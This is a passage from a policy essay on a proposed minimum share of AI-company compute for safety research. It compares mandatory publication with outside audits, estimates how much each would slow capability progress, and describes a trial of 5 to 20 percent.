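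| 0.6: half of it is disguised capability research | Progress 9% slower | Progress 30% slower |
| 1: all of it is disguised capability research | Progress 25% slower | Progress 44% slower |

Publication speeds up the field if companies are honest, but slows it if they would otherwise cheat on a large scale, especially if their secrets would leak anyway. The publication rule is therefore most useful when the safety minimum is high, because companies then have the strongest reason to cheat, and less useful at the 5 percent starting level.

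Publication might also weaken the AI race. *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* (2026) argues that if companies were forced to share their internal models, each would invest less in frontier coding ability because it could use its rivals' work. This effect would be weaker under the minimum for published safety research, because a company's main capability research would stay secret.

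Companies would also still have some reasons to make discoveries even if they had to share them. Bostrom points out that copying takes time, which gives the inventor a temporary lead, and that an inventor can profit from owning assets that the idea makes more valuable. For example, an AI company with far more chips than its rivals might willingly publish a method that works only at enormous scale. Bostrom concludes that a general rule requiring openness could speed up or slow down technical progress.

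Published methods also remain available if the rules later collapse. The AI Futures Project's larger plan is for an agreement with China under which companies would publish new algorithms even if regulators banned their use. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects that a country that broke the agreement could adopt all the banned methods at once. A domestic rule has a similar weakness, because Chinese companies could read the results without having to obey the compute limits. Partly for this reason, the AI Futures Project would have American companies publish only their safety research until there is an international agreement.

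### Auditors instead of publication

The AI Futures Project considers outside auditors a competitive alternative. The auditors would check that the company used the compute for safety research and estimate the spillover into capabilities, and the regulator would adjust the minimum accordingly.

Suppose the regulator wants each company's effective capability research to stay at 10 percent of its compute. With a spillover of 0.2, a company can spend 25 percent on safety and 5 percent on capabilities. If auditors find that the spillover is 0.4, the safety research alone uses up the 10 percent, and dedicated capability research has to stop. If the spillover is 1, safety research also has to fall, to 10 percent.

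This approach would let safety teams use the company's best models and code without giving them to rivals, but it would rely entirely on the auditors' estimate. The auditors would need a large sample of projects, and access that the company could not withdraw when the findings began to cost it money. In *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026), a METR employee who works on such audits expects them to achieve a lot, but thinks anything less than full transparency makes it harder to know whether to trust powerful AI systems.

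A regulator could combine publication and auditing. Companies could publish findings about how dangerous a model is by default, since these are useful to outsiders and usually don't explain how to build a better model. New training methods are more likely to help capability teams, so auditors could examine them before anyone decides whether to publish.

The AI Futures Project recommends trying a safety minimum of 5 to 20 percent now. A trial could randomly assign comparable projects to publication or confidential audit. Auditors could then compare how useful each group's research was for safety and how often capability teams at any company used it.
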